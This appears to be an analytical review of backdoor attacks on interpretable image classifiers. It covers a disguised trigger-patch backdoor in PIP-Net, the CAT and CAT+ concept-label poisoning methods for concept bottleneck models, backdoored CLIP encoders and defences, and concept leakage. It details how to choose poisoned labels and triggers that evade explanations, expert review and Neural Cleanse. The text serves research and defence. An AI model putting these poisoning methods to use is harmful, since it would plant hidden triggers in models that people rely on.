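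An auditor who had the attacker's altered training images could use them for the display, which might then reveal a prototype that responded to the trigger. But the attacker has good reason to hand over only the clean images. Even the altered images might not expose a disguised backdoor, because that attack is meant to work without a prototype for the trigger.

The explanation of a single triggered image is more likely to reveal the backdoor, because that image contains the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek found that it sometimes did. In their failed cases, the prediction stayed the same, the explanation highlighted the trigger, or both. They report that failures were confined to a particular corner or a particular trigger. A reader who received one of those images could have discovered the backdoor. Baniecki and Biecek do not report how many of the successful attacks left the trigger visible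 in the explanation, so the 91.0% in the table is not the share of images on which the backdoor both worked and stayed hidden. Their evidence that it can stay hidden is a set of examples they selected.

### The failure to abstain on unfamiliar images

PIP-Net was also supposed to abstain on unfamiliar images. Its head has no negative weights and adds no constant, so an image without any relevant prototypes should score near zero for every class. A user can take such scores as a sign that the image is unlike the training data.

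Nauta and colleagues tested the claim that PIP-Net abstains on data unlike its training data. They chose thresholds at which a model accepts 95% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. A model trained on cats and dogs accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. The follow-up on medical images repeats the claim.

Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce these results. Their models for skin lesions and X-rays accepted about 65% of the CUB birds as familiar, even with thresholds more favourable than the one Nauta and colleagues proposed, and never abstained as intended. The comparison is inexact because the earlier tests used models of pets, birds and cars with many more classes. Still, birds look less like bone X-rays than like cats, so the task should have been easier for the medical models.

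The softmax step may be part of the reason. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) describes it as conserving probability at each position, since the shares always add up to 1. A patch of feathers therefore has to count towards one or more prototypes, however unfamiliar it is. The model can abstain only if such patches go to prototypes that carry no weight for any class, or are spread so thinly that no prototype gets a large share. The architecture guarantees neither, and a model trained only on skin images has had little opportunity to learn which prototypes feathers should go to.

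Reliable abstention might not have stopped the backdoor, because most of a triggered image is an ordinary lesion or bone. But the failure still matters because Nauta and colleagues present abstention as a safeguard within the design, and users could easily assume it works.

### How strong the evidence is

Baniecki and Biecek gave the attacker full access to the data and the model, including control over its training. Their experiment shows that an attacker with this access can make PIP-Net's explanations unreliable on chosen images. A hospital might face such an attacker if it buys a trained model, but not if it trains PIP-Net itself on images it has checked.

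No clinicians took part in the study. A dermatologist might find the substituted evidence implausible, or might spot the patch in the corner of the photograph without the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek chose visible patches as triggers to see whether the explanations highlighted them. They expect less conspicuous triggers, such as a change in sharpness or colour temperature, to be worth studying, but a reader could not mark either change with a box on the image.

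They present the results as evidence against preferring interpretable networks to opaque ones where security matters. This claim goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the experiment did not test an ordinary network under the same attack. The results show that PIP-Net's design does not prevent a disguised backdoor, but not whether a backdoor would be easier or harder to disguise in an ordinary network. The need for a disguise, and the loss of reliability that came with it, suggest that the explanations hinder an attacker at least somewhat.

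Baniecki and Biecek posted the paper in March 2025, and the journal *Machine Learning* published it later that year. Since then, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the PIP-Net attack or a defence tested against it. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) attacked eight ballot-reading models, including two ProtoPNets, but they altered the ballots rather than the models' training.

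Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues showed that people can correct PIP-Net's use of accidental cues by disabling an undesired prototype, such as one that responds to text. This would be of limited use against a disguised backdoor, because it requires a prototype that represents the undesired feature. If the trigger acts through a prototype for ordinary benign skin, the user has no obvious reason to suspect that prototype, and disabling it also removes legitimate evidence.

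Baniecki and Biecek mention ProtoPDebug, a method for correcting prototype networks with human feedback, as a possible defence, but they did not test it. For a single suspicious image, a doctor could cover each corner in turn and see whether the diagnosis changes. That check would work as well on an ordinary network, because it does not use the prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek also expected a backdoor to be much easier to discover in a concept bottleneck model, where a reader can compare named concepts with the image. They knew of no one who had tried to plant one there.

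## A backdoor written into the concept labels

Baniecki and Biecek expected a concept bottleneck model (CBM) to resist attack better than a prototype network, partly because readers can compare its named concepts with the photograph. A CBM also has no stored pictures to replace, and its fixed list of concepts leaves less room for shortcuts, or at least means that any shortcut will have a name. They thought an attacker would need a more sophisticated method, such as tampering with how people or software generate and label the concepts.

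*Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this approach with two attacks, CAT and CAT+, which corrupt the concept labels in the training data. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in April 2026, but the preprint dates from October 2024, five months before Baniecki and Biecek wrote that no work on backdoors in CBMs existed.

The PIP-Net attack was designed to keep its trigger out of the explanation. In CAT, the trigger is a combination of concept values, so a reader could in principle see it in the interpretable layer.

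### A trigger made of attributes

Each training example for a CBM consists of a photograph, a row of yes-or-no concept labels and a class. The attacker picks a small share of the examples, sets the same concept labels to the same fixed values in each, and changes the class to a chosen target, leaving the photographs unchanged. A photograph of a woodpecker might now have the class "albatross" and 20 altered concept labels, including "olive eyes" and "needle-shaped bill". If the attack works, the trained model predicts "albatross" whenever those 20 concepts take those values.

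The attacker needs access to the training data but not control of the training itself. Lai and colleagues consider this realistic because concept labels often come from crowd workers or public checklists. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Lai, Yang and colleagues add that such labels are numerous, subjective and often wrong, so a few false ones attract little attention.

False labels are harder to spot in Lai and colleagues' version of the CUB bird data because it keeps the variation between individual birds. Koh and colleagues removed that variation with a majority vote, so a poisoned row in their version would differ visibly from the others of its species.

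Because nothing in the photographs indicates the trigger, the encoder can reproduce the false concept labels only by memorising the altered examples. The lasting effect is on the classification head, which learns to associate a combination of concepts with the wrong class.

### How the attacker chooses the concepts

CAT chooses concepts that barely help predict the target class. The attacker takes all the examples of that class and an equal number from other classes, fits a logistic regression that predicts the class from the concepts, and selects the concepts with the smallest weights. The idea is that people and models largely ignore such concepts. CAT then sets them all to whichever value is rarer in the dataset, so if most labels are "no", the trigger sets every selected concept to "yes".

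CAT+ builds the trigger one concept at a time. At each step it tries setting every concept to yes and to no, and keeps the choice most strongly associated with the target class. The measure is

Z = (p − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₀)/p)

where p₀ is the target's share of all examples and p is its share once the concept has the chosen value. If albatrosses made up 0.5% of the birds but 5% of those with a hooked bill, Z would be about 0.45. If they made up only 1% of the birds with a hooked bill, it would be about 0.01. Choosing 20 concepts this way took under 30 seconds.

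In the main experiments, the trigger consisted of 20 of the 116 concepts in CUB and 17 of the 85 in Animals with Attributes (AwA), which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Before the attack, the models classified 80.70% of the birds and 84.68% of the animals correctly. The table gives percentages for one target class in each dataset.

| Images | Examples poisoned | Clean accuracy, CAT | Success, CAT | Clean accuracy, CAT+ | Success, CAT+ | Success, random concepts |
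|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2 | 80.39 | 24.36 | 80.26 | 77.65 | 0.36 |
| CUB | 5 | 78.22 | 35.90 | 78.82 | 87.51 | 1.27 |
| CUB | 10 | 75.03 | 59.28 | 75.53 | 93.01 | 5.78 |
| AwA | 2 | 83.00 | 31.43 | 82.87 | 25.32 | 1.58 |
| AwA | 5 | 80.87 | 50.03 | 80.62 | 45.37 | 2.76 |
| AwA | 10 | 76.13 | 64.80 | 76.99 | 65.32 | 8.96 |

The 2% condition on CUB is the most worrying because CAT+ succeeded 77.65% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point, a drop that no routine test would detect. At 10%, the attack succeeded 93.01% of the time, but accuracy fell by more than five points. On AwA, CAT+ had no clear advantage over the simpler method.

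The choice of target matters more than any of this. Lai and colleagues repeated the 10% attack on CUB with 50 different target species. The success rate of CAT+ ranged from 0.03% to 95.11%, with a median of about 23%, and it stayed below 10% for 13 species. The headline figure of 93.01% is the second highest of the 50. CAT had a higher median, about 33%, so the large advantage of CAT+ in the table is partly due to which species came first in the list.

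This spread also weakens one of their explanations. They attribute the difference between the datasets to CUB's more detailed concepts, which they say give an attacker more room, and conclude that finer explanations may make a model easier to attack. But the difference between 93% and 65% is small compared with the differences among bird species, and the two models' concept counts, 116 and 85, are not very different.

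Someone with access to the training data could catch the attack by counting the images per species, without looking at any concepts. Each of the 200 species accounts for about 0.5% of the CUB images, so poisoning 10% of the images gives the target species about twenty false examples for every real one, and poisoning 2% gives it about four. A user who received only the finished model could not do this count.

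### Overwritten scores and altered photographs

All the success rates in the table come from a test that no outside attacker could carry out. Lai and colleagues ran each test photograph through the encoder to get its concept scores, replaced the scores of the trigger concepts with the trigger values, and passed the result to the head. They acknowledge that this is a controlled setting and that a real attacker could supply only an image.

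Users of a CBM also overwrite concept scores to correct its mistakes, and this is supposed to change the prediction. CAT+ overwrites 20 concepts with values associated with the target species, which might push even an unpoisoned model towards that species. The published results do not include the same test on a clean model. At 1% poisoning, the lowest rate reported, CAT+ succeeded 57.70% of the time. The rise from there to 93.01% as more examples are poisoned must be due to the attack, but part of the initial 57.70% may not be. CAT's success rates are lower but are clearer evidence of a backdoor, because the concepts it overwrites should have little influence on a clean model's prediction.

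To attack through images, Lai and colleagues trained a second network to alter each photograph so that the poisoned CBM would predict the trigger concepts, with a penalty for large changes. With the strongest CAT+ setting, the attack success rate on the CUB test set was 53.29%. The altered pictures had an average structural similarity of 0.92 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Lai and colleagues call the changes largely imperceptible, but they acknowledge limits in similarity in the caption to their examples, and they did not ask people to judge the pictures.

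Besides poisoning labels, this attacker needs the concept predictions of the model under attack, because the second network learns from them. An attacker with that access might not need a backdoor. Hoffmann and colleagues had already shifted ProtoPNet's matches with faint noise and no poisoning, and Baniecki and Biecek cite earlier work on CBMs' robustness to altered inputs. Lai and colleagues do not report how often similar changes to the photographs would make a clean CBM predict the target class. Without that comparison, the 53.29% shows that images can activate the trigger, but not how much the poisoned labels contributed.

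### Whether experts could spot the trigger

Lai and colleagues tested how hard the trigger is to detect by showing three computer vision experts 60 rows of bird concepts, 30 with the trigger and 30 without. The experts knew the split and had to pick out the rows with the trigger. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that can read images, did the same task three times.

The paper's main text reports the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged samples that really were attacked, with recall, the share of attacked samples that the judge flagged:

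F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The experts had F1 scores of 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061, and GPT-4V scored between 0.605 and 0.652. Even the higher scores are little evidence of partial success, because a judge who flagged all 60 samples without reading them would score 0.667, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. GPT-4V did worse than this in every run, and the best expert did only slightly better.

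One can reconstruct the judges' answers from the precision and recall in an appendix. The expert with an F1 of 0.674 flagged 59 of the 60 samples. The expert with an F1 of 0.061 flagged three, of which one was attacked. GPT-4V flagged between 56 and 59, and the few it cleared had all been attacked. Overall accuracy ranged from 43.3% to 51.7%, which is about chance. The differences in F1 therefore reflect how readily each judge flagged samples. None of the judges showed any real ability to tell attacked samples from clean ones, which supports the claim of stealth better than the F1 scores do.

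However, it supports the claim only under the conditions of this test. The experts were instructed to avoid relying on the photographs or the class labels, which ruled out the comparison that Baniecki and Biecek had counted on. One expert said afterwards that he had looked at how the concepts related to the images anyway, and complained that much of the data was mislabelled. The comparison might not have helped much with such noisy labels, but the experiment does not settle the question.

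The experts also judged by eye. If all the attacked samples carried the same trigger, 30 of the 60 rows shared the same values for 20 concepts. A person scanning 116 columns could easily miss this, but a short program searching for repeated combinations would probably find it.

Neural Cleanse, a standard tool for finding backdoors, also failed when Lai and colleagues tested it on CAT. For each class, the tool searches for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the model predict that class for any image, and treats an unusually small change as suspicious. CAT has no fixed pattern of pixels for it to find. The tool flagged two species that the backdoor did not target and missed the target species.

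### A readable layer with an unreadable head

The CBM that Lai and colleagues attacked predicts the species from the concepts with a small neural network of 512 hidden units. It therefore lacks one of the features that make CBMs attractive, because readers can see the concepts that go into this head but can't check how it uses them. A linear head for 116 concepts and 200 species would have 23,200 weights, each measuring how much one concept counts toward one species. The network has about 162,000 weights, and none has such a meaning, because the effect of "black wing" depends on the other concepts.

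The attack plants its rule in the model's head. To find the rule, a reader would have to analyze the head like any ordinary network or try out combinations of concepts.

A linear head would probably make the backdoor harder to build and easier to see. It adds up the contributions of the concepts, so half of the trigger has roughly half the effect, and the head cannot respond only to the complete trigger. To overturn most predictions, the trigger concepts would need large weights for the target species, and these would also affect clean birds that share some of the trigger values. The weights would look suspicious with CAT, because concepts unrelated to albatrosses would count heavily towards them. With CAT+ they might look normal, since its trigger concepts are associated with the target species anyway.

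Lai and colleagues do not test a linear head, so this argument remains untested. Their results for smaller triggers give some indirect evidence about sparsity, because a head that uses only five concepts per species, like those Norrenbrock and colleagues build, leaves few concepts for a trigger. With 10% poisoning on CUB, CAT+ succeeded 26.65% of the time with two concepts, 42.45% with five and 93.01% with 20. On AwA, a five-concept trigger succeeded 5.39% of the time. On a collection of fruit photographs with 58 concepts, a five-concept trigger succeeded 75.89% of the time after only 2% poisoning. If these results carry over to sparse heads, sparsity would hinder the attack on some datasets and hardly at all on others.

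A readable head would not protect the encoder from attack either. PIP-Net has a sparse linear head, and its attackers changed the diagnosis by altering the scores that the head receives. A similar attack on a CBM would train the encoder to output false but plausible concepts whenever a patch appears in the photograph. The head could still be entirely sound, so a reader would have to notice that the concepts did not fit the photograph to discover the attack.

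The evidence so far therefore supports only part of Baniecki and Biecek's expectation. Triggering CAT+ from a photograph is harder than adding a patch to the corner of an image, and it worked at most about half the time in the published test. Planting the backdoor is easier in one respect, because the attacker only has to edit labels, whereas the PIP-Net attack required control over training. The only experiment discouraged readers from using the photographs, so it is unknown whether they would discover the backdoor more easily.

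### Splitting the concepts among several heads

Soon after the preprint, a group with several of the same members proposed a defence called ConceptGuard (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Guarding the Gate*). It converts each concept's name into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups concepts whose names have similar meanings. It trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on the class. If all the trigger concepts fall into one group, only one model learns the backdoor and the others outvote it.

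The method guarantees that a prediction is safe as long as the number of concepts in the trigger, k, is no more than half the correct class's original lead in votes, with a small adjustment for ties. A trigger of k concepts can reach at most k groups. Each affected model can switch its vote from the correct class to another, so the lead shrinks by at most 2k votes.

With four groups, as in the main CUB experiment, the lead cannot exceed four votes, so the guarantee covers triggers of at most two concepts. With the six groups that Lai and colleagues used for AwA, it covers at most three. The triggers in their experiments had 20 concepts for CUB and 17 for AwA. The proof also treats a group without trigger concepts as unaffected, although the poisoned examples keep their false class labels in every group.

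The measured protection is much better than the guarantee suggests. With 5% poisoning, voting reduced the success rate of CAT+ from 89.68% to 17.16% on CUB and from 63.81% to 9.24% on AwA. With 10% poisoning on CUB, CAT+ still succeeded 34.21% of the time, down from 92.40%. Voting also raised the accuracy of an unpoisoned CUB model from 81.65% to 83.03%.

The results depend on the number of groups in a way that is hard to predict. On AwA, using four groups cut CAT+'s success rate to 5.36% but left CAT's at 48.77%, slightly above the 48.24% without any defence. With five groups, CAT fell to 10.54% but CAT+ rose to 67.54%. With six or more, both attacks stayed below 18%. A defender who did not know which attack to expect could not have told that four or five groups was a bad choice. On CUB, when CAT used a trigger of 23 concepts, the defence lowered the attack's success rate from 32.48% to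 25.56% with 5% poisoning, but raised it slightly with 2% and 10%.

Lai and colleagues write that ConceptGuard preserves the interpretability of CBMs. The concepts keep their names, but each voting model has its own head with 512 hidden units, so the reader has to trust four or more unreadable steps instead of one. The defence lowers the attack's success rate but does not identify which concepts form the trigger.

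### Encoders trained by someone else

Many newer CBMs replace hand-made concept labels with scores computed using CLIP, a model trained on images and captions that places pictures and text in a shared internal space. An attacker then has no concept labels to falsify, but the CBM's owner has to trust an encoder that somebody else trained.

Researchers have planted backdoors in such encoders in several ways. *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), in its review of earlier attacks, describes one that trains CLIP to place images with a trigger close to images of a target class. A CBM built on that encoder would presumably assign the target class's concepts to a triggered image. Its explanation would then be complete and consistent with the prediction, and a reader could discover that it described the wrong object only by comparing it with the photograph.

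Hu and colleagues plant a backdoor without a visible patch or any other change to the images. They choose a concept that occurs naturally in the images, such as water, find the 1% of training images where it is strongest, and relabel them with the target class. In their illustration, the poisoned classifier labels a duck on the water as a boat. They attacked ordinary CLIP-based classifiers, not CBMs, so any implication for CBMs is conjecture. If a CBM with a linear head learned this rule, "water" might appear with a large weight for "boat", and a reader would have little reason to question it.

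## Concept scores that carry hidden information about the answer

Ordinary training can leave information about the answer in the concept scores of a concept bottleneck model (CBM), even when the scores look correct. This leakage requires no attacker, unlike the backdoors in PIP-Net and CBMs.

Suppose a CBM has to tell apart two kinds of animal, A and B, using only the concept "striped". Every animal of both kinds has stripes, so the concept gives no clue to the answer. But the encoder outputs 0.95 for every A and 0.80 for every B. A person correctly reads both scores as "striped", while a head that predicts A whenever the score is above 0.875 never makes a mistake. A linear head can do this by computing 40 × score − 35, which gives 3 for an A and −3 for a B.

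The explanation would show the score, weight and total exactly as the model computed them, but a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that stripes distinguish A from B.

Mutual information, written I, quantifies the problem. It measures how many bits of uncertainty about one quantity are removed by learning another. If A and B are equally common, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. Learning that the animal has stripes doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so I(true concept; label) = 1 − 1 = 0. The score determines the label exactly, so I(predicted concept; label) = 1 − 0 = 1.

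Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses this comparison to define two kinds of leakage, following earlier work. Task leakage occurs when

I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the score for one concept contains more information about a different concept than the true value does:

I(predicted concept i; true concept j) > I(true concept i; true concept j)

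Leakage also interferes with corrections, because entering a true concept value can make the model's answer wrong. If a user looks at a B, confirms that it has stripes and overwrites the 0.80 with 1, the total becomes 40 − 35 = 5, and the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

### Predicting odd and even from irrelevant concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, created almost the same situation with real images. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Their CBM had to predict whether a digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither concept was true of any remaining image, so a model that used only the concepts could do no better than guess, but the CBM was right 69% of the time.

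Mahinpei and colleagues trained the encoder on the concepts alone, and only afterwards trained the head on its scores, so the encoder was never trained to improve the head's predictions. They explain the result by the fact that a classifier's probability depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". The score therefore preserves some information about where the image lies among all the others. The direction along which these digits varied most was enough alone to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy, and the scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along that direction.

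In a second experiment, on artificial data, Mahinpei and colleagues showed leakage between concepts. Each example had three independent coordinates, and the label was "yes" if at least two were positive. They gave a CBM only two of the three concepts, "the first is positive" and "the second is positive". These two concepts determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time. Otherwise "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so a model that uses only the concepts' true values can reach at most 75% accuracy. The CBM exceeded 90% when the researchers trained its encoder and head together and gave the concepts a low enough weight in training.

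The missing information had leaked into the other two scores. Each predicted the sign of the third coordinate with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. Even when the model had all three concepts, each score predicted the other two with AUCs above 0.6. Leakage also made one concept appear more important in the explanation than it was in the rule that generated the labels.

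An obvious remedy is to give the model a spare unit for the missing concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this, the spare unit predicted the third sign with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, which they take to mean that it did not reliably learn the concept. That figure is hard to interpret, because a unit with an AUC near 0 has learned the concept in reverse and is as informative as one with an AUC near 1. The other two units still predicted the third sign with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, which is clearer evidence that the spare unit did not remove the information from them.

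Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between the units. They could still predict each concept from units assigned to other concepts, partly because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

### How the training method changes leakage

Developers can train a CBM in three ways. In joint training, the encoder and the head learn together, so training rewards the encoder for scores that help the head predict the label. A setting determines how much weight the concepts get relative to the label. In sequential training, the encoder learns only the concepts, and the head then learns from the encoder's scores. This removes the incentive to add information about the label, but the head can still use any that the scores contain, as it did with the digits. In independent training, the head learns from the true yes-or-no concept values.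 It is never trained on scores such as 0.95 or 0.80, so it cannot learn to use the difference between them.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared these methods on the CUB bird images and on hospital records. The hospital task was to predict early warning scores, which range from 0 to 15, for 17,289 patients using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". They call a model soft if its head receives decimal scores and hard if it receives only yes or no. Concept accuracy in the table is the percentage of test examples for which the model got every concept right.

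| Model | Birds, all concepts right | Birds, species right | Patients, all concepts right | Patients, warning score right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 | 38.7 | 45.9 |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1 | 73.9 | 38.7 | 47.6 |
| Soft, joint, concept weight 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Soft, joint, concept weight 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
| Soft, joint, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
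| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Hard, each concept predicted from earlier ones | 81.4 | 81.7 | 41.0 | 48.5 |

On the birds, joint training with a concept weight of 0.1 gave almost ten percentage points higher species accuracy than independent training, while concept accuracy was about the same (47.9% and 48.1%). Comparing the models by concept accuracy would therefore give no sign that one of them got much of its information in another way. Part of the gain may be harmless, because a head trained on the encoder's own scores can also learn which concepts the encoder tends to get wrong.

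With a weight of 0.01, the model almost never got all 112 concepts right but still identified 82.1% of the birds. Anyone with the true concept labels would notice this problem. The pattern was similar but smaller in the hospital data, where concept accuracy fell from 38.7% to 32.1% while the accuracy of the warning score hardly changed.

Havasi and colleagues conclude from the table that leakage damages concept accuracy and that hard models avoid this. The comparison between soft and hard models on the birds supports this conclusion less than it seems to. The encoder in the independent soft model learns only the concepts, exactly as in the hard model, so leakage cannot explain why the soft model scored 48.1% and the hard model 68.0%. Training length might explain the gap, since the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft models for 60. The hard model also had a two-layer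 network as its head, while the soft models had a linear one.

Their correction test is better evidence. They replaced groups of concepts with the true values and measured how often the model then predicted the right label. The independent and hard models improved, but the sequential and joint models soon got worse and still mislabelled some examples even with every concept set to its true value. The heads of these models had learned to use small differences between scores, which the corrections erased. A developer with labelled concepts can run this test on any CBM. Unlike concept accuracy, it can expose a leak in a model whose concepts all look right.

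### What rounding the scores costs

Rounding removes the leak in the stripes example because 0.95 and 0.80 both become 1. The model's accuracy then drops to 50%, the highest accuracy possible from the concept alone.

Rounding also discards legitimate information about how certain the encoder is. The hard models of Havasi and colleagues keep some of it by drawing 200 sets of yes-or-no values according to the encoder's probabilities, running the head on each set and averaging the results. The basic hard model still identified fewer birds correctly than the best soft model, 79.5% against 82.7%. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to the encoder predicting each concept separately, which allows impossible combinations such as an animal with both fur and scales. Predicting each concept from the image and the concepts before it raised bird accuracy to 81.7%, but increased the time for each pass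 through the hospital data from 27 seconds to 173.

Yes-or-no values can also leak, but only through errors. If the encoder rounded to "striped" for every A and "not striped" for every B, the head could again separate them perfectly, but the concept would be wrong for half the animals. Rounded values that always match the true labels contain no information beyond those labels. Rounding therefore turns a hidden leak into errors that a person with the true labels can find.

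Mahinpei and colleagues nevertheless warn that leakage may be a problem with any form of concept score. They created meaningless concepts by splitting the space of digit images in two at random, so that "yes" meant only that an image fell on one side of the split. The task was again to tell odd from even, this time using the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. A network reached 55.8% accuracy from the true yes-or-no values of one random concept and 78.3% from those of 100. With an encoder's decimal scores for the same concepts, accuracy was 59.2% and 92.4%.

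Under Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, the 78.3% is not leakage, because the information is in the true values. It shows instead that high accuracy does not prove that a CBM's concepts have anything to do with its task, since the answers to enough arbitrary questions about an image will help identify it. Decimal scores raise the accuracy from 78.3% to 92.4%. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using such gaps for debugging, because a head that does much better with decimals than with yes-or-no values may indicate that the list of concepts is unsuitable.

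Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues try to remove the leak while keeping decimal scores. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, they propose Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random units switched off, and report that the resulting scores contain no leaked information.

### Routes around the concepts

A side channel, such as the direct connection that Koh and colleagues discussed, carries information to the head without passing it through the named concepts. One version, the hybrid CBM, adds unnamed units beside the concept scores, and training determines what they represent.

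Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, and the head receives the whole list. The reader sees only one score computed from the list, such as 0.95 for "striped". Two animals with the same score could have different lists, so the head could tell them apart even if the displayed score were rounded.

The side channel that Havasi and colleagues designed is easier to monitor. It consists of unnamed yes-or-no units, 100 of them for the birds, and a user can choose to predict without it. A small additional network then estimates what the unnamed units would probably be, given only the named concepts, so nothing further about the image gets through. Comparing the predictions with and without the channel yields an estimate of completeness:

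completeness = I(label; concepts) / I(label; concepts and image)

A value of 1 means the image contains nothing useful beyond the concepts. In the stripes example, the value would be 0 because the concept contributes nothing and the images separate the animals perfectly.

Havasi and colleagues tested the channel by training models on only some of the concepts. With the channel, the hard model was about as accurate as a leaky joint model. When the channel was removed, accuracy fell to that of a hard model trained without one. Correcting concepts still worked. The channel now held the information that would otherwise have hidden in the concept scores. The amount of this information was known, but not its content, because Havasi and colleagues concede that the channel's unnamed units may be impossible to interpret. In a pneumonia model, such a unit could respond to the word "portable" on the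 X-ray, and the explanation would show only that the model relied on something outside the list of concepts.

### Why training permits leakage

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage follows from the CBM training objective. The objective rewards each unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but does not penalize it for containing other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective. They conclude that the name "bottleneck" is misleading, because nothing restricts the units to information about their concepts.

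The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training objective. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the unit's output towards 3 when the true value is yes and −3 when it is no. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to about 2.94 on the scale that CBMs commonly use before converting scores to probabilities, and 0.80 corresponds to about 1.39. The squared distances of these values from 3 are 0.003 and 2.6, so nearly all of the penalty in the stripes example would fall on the B animals. Reducing it would move their score towards that of the A animals. The method also adds random noise to each unit during training, which makes small differences harder to exploit.

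The penalty still trades off against the reward for predicting the label, so the encoder may keep some of the difference if the label is weighted much more heavily. The penalty also requires the true concept value for every training example.

Almudévar and colleagues raise a related objection to the way users correct CBMs. A plain "yes" means a probability of exactly 1, which is infinite on the scale used before conversion to probabilities, so it has no defined value there. Developers usually substitute the 95th percentile of the unit's observed values. In the stripes example, that percentile is the value the unit takes for an A, so confirming the stripes on a B would again change the answer to A.

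### Measuring how much has leaked

A developer who wants to know whether a trained model leaks could compute the two sides of Espinosa Zarlenga's inequality and subtract. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a different quantity, the information that the predicted concepts add for someone who already knows the true ones:

I(label; predicted concepts | true concepts) = H(label | true concepts) − H(label | predicted and true concepts)

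H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the stripes example the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the leakage is 1 bit, as before. The two approaches can disagree, however, because the rules of mutual information imply that

I(predicted; label) − I(true; label) = I(label; predicted | true) − I(label; true | predicted)

The right-hand side is the leaked information minus the information about the label that the encoder lost by predicting the concepts badly. If the two amounts are equal, the right-hand side is zero even though the model leaks.

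With four equally common animals, one for each combination of striped or plain and land or water, the true value of "striped" carries 1 bit of information about which animal it is. If the encoder's score for "striped" instead tracked whether the animal lives in water, it would also carry 1 bit. The difference between the two amounts would be 0, but Makonnen and colleagues' measure would give 1 bit.

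The leakage estimate compares the uncertainty of two classifiers trained to predict the label, one from the true concepts and the other from the true and predicted concepts together. It was tested on artificial data, where a formula rather than a trained encoder generated the predicted concepts and mixed in a chosen amount of extra information. Across 30 levels of leakage and nearly all settings, the estimate fell when the true leakage fell. It varied considerably with the type of classifier, and a few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, gave the steadiest results.

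Makonnen and colleagues report only preliminary results for trained models. The measure behaved as they expected on jointly trained CBMs, and they leave real datasets to future work. An estimate also depends on the classifiers being good enough. If the classifier that receives the predicted concepts cannot learn how the scores encode the label, the estimate will miss leakage that the model's own head uses.

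All of these measures need the true concept values for the examples they examine. These labels exist for the CUB birds but usually not for newer CBMs that compute their concepts with CLIP, so an auditor would first have to label a sample by hand. Even an accurate result measures only how much information leaks, without identifying it. A leak of 1 bit could come from a real feature of the animal that the concept list left out, or from the background of the photograph.

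### The case for keeping some leakage

The defence of leakage starts from the fact that concept lists are incomplete. For example, a model cannot reliably recognize reptiles without a concept like "scales". If the list lacks that concept, a model without leakage will make errors that an ordinary network would avoid. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that few people would accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability. To avoid that loss, the head must get the missing information from outside the true concepts.

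Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the additional part of the representation contains the information about the label that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction overwrites. A user can then correct a concept without destroying that additional information. To encourage this, training includes a step that overwrites all the concepts with their true values and still requires the model to predict the right label. For a concept embedding model, this increased training time by about 10%.

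The main demonstration used the CUB birds with only 22 concepts. A model with no side channel and an independently trained head identified 47.61% of the birds, while a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed units, trained with the additional step, identified 73.31%. Both predicted the concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 93.90% and 93.65%. Corrections also improved the hybrid model, although large hybrid models trained without the additional step had hardly responded to them.

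The failures that Havasi and colleagues observed occur when a correction overwrites the number that holds the leaked information. Corrections can work if that information is in other units and the head has been trained with corrected concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga also tries to show that the leaky model uses the concepts in the same way as the model without a side channel. Of the five units with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.31 on average. Two models without a side channel that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and a hybrid model trained without the additional step shared only 2.01 with the model that had no side channel.

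The overlap is striking, given that the hybrid model had 522 units. But it covers only the largest weights, and 500 small contributions can together outweigh five large ones. The unnamed units evidently have a large effect on the predictions, since the hybrid model gained more than 25 percentage points of accuracy with practically the same concept scores.

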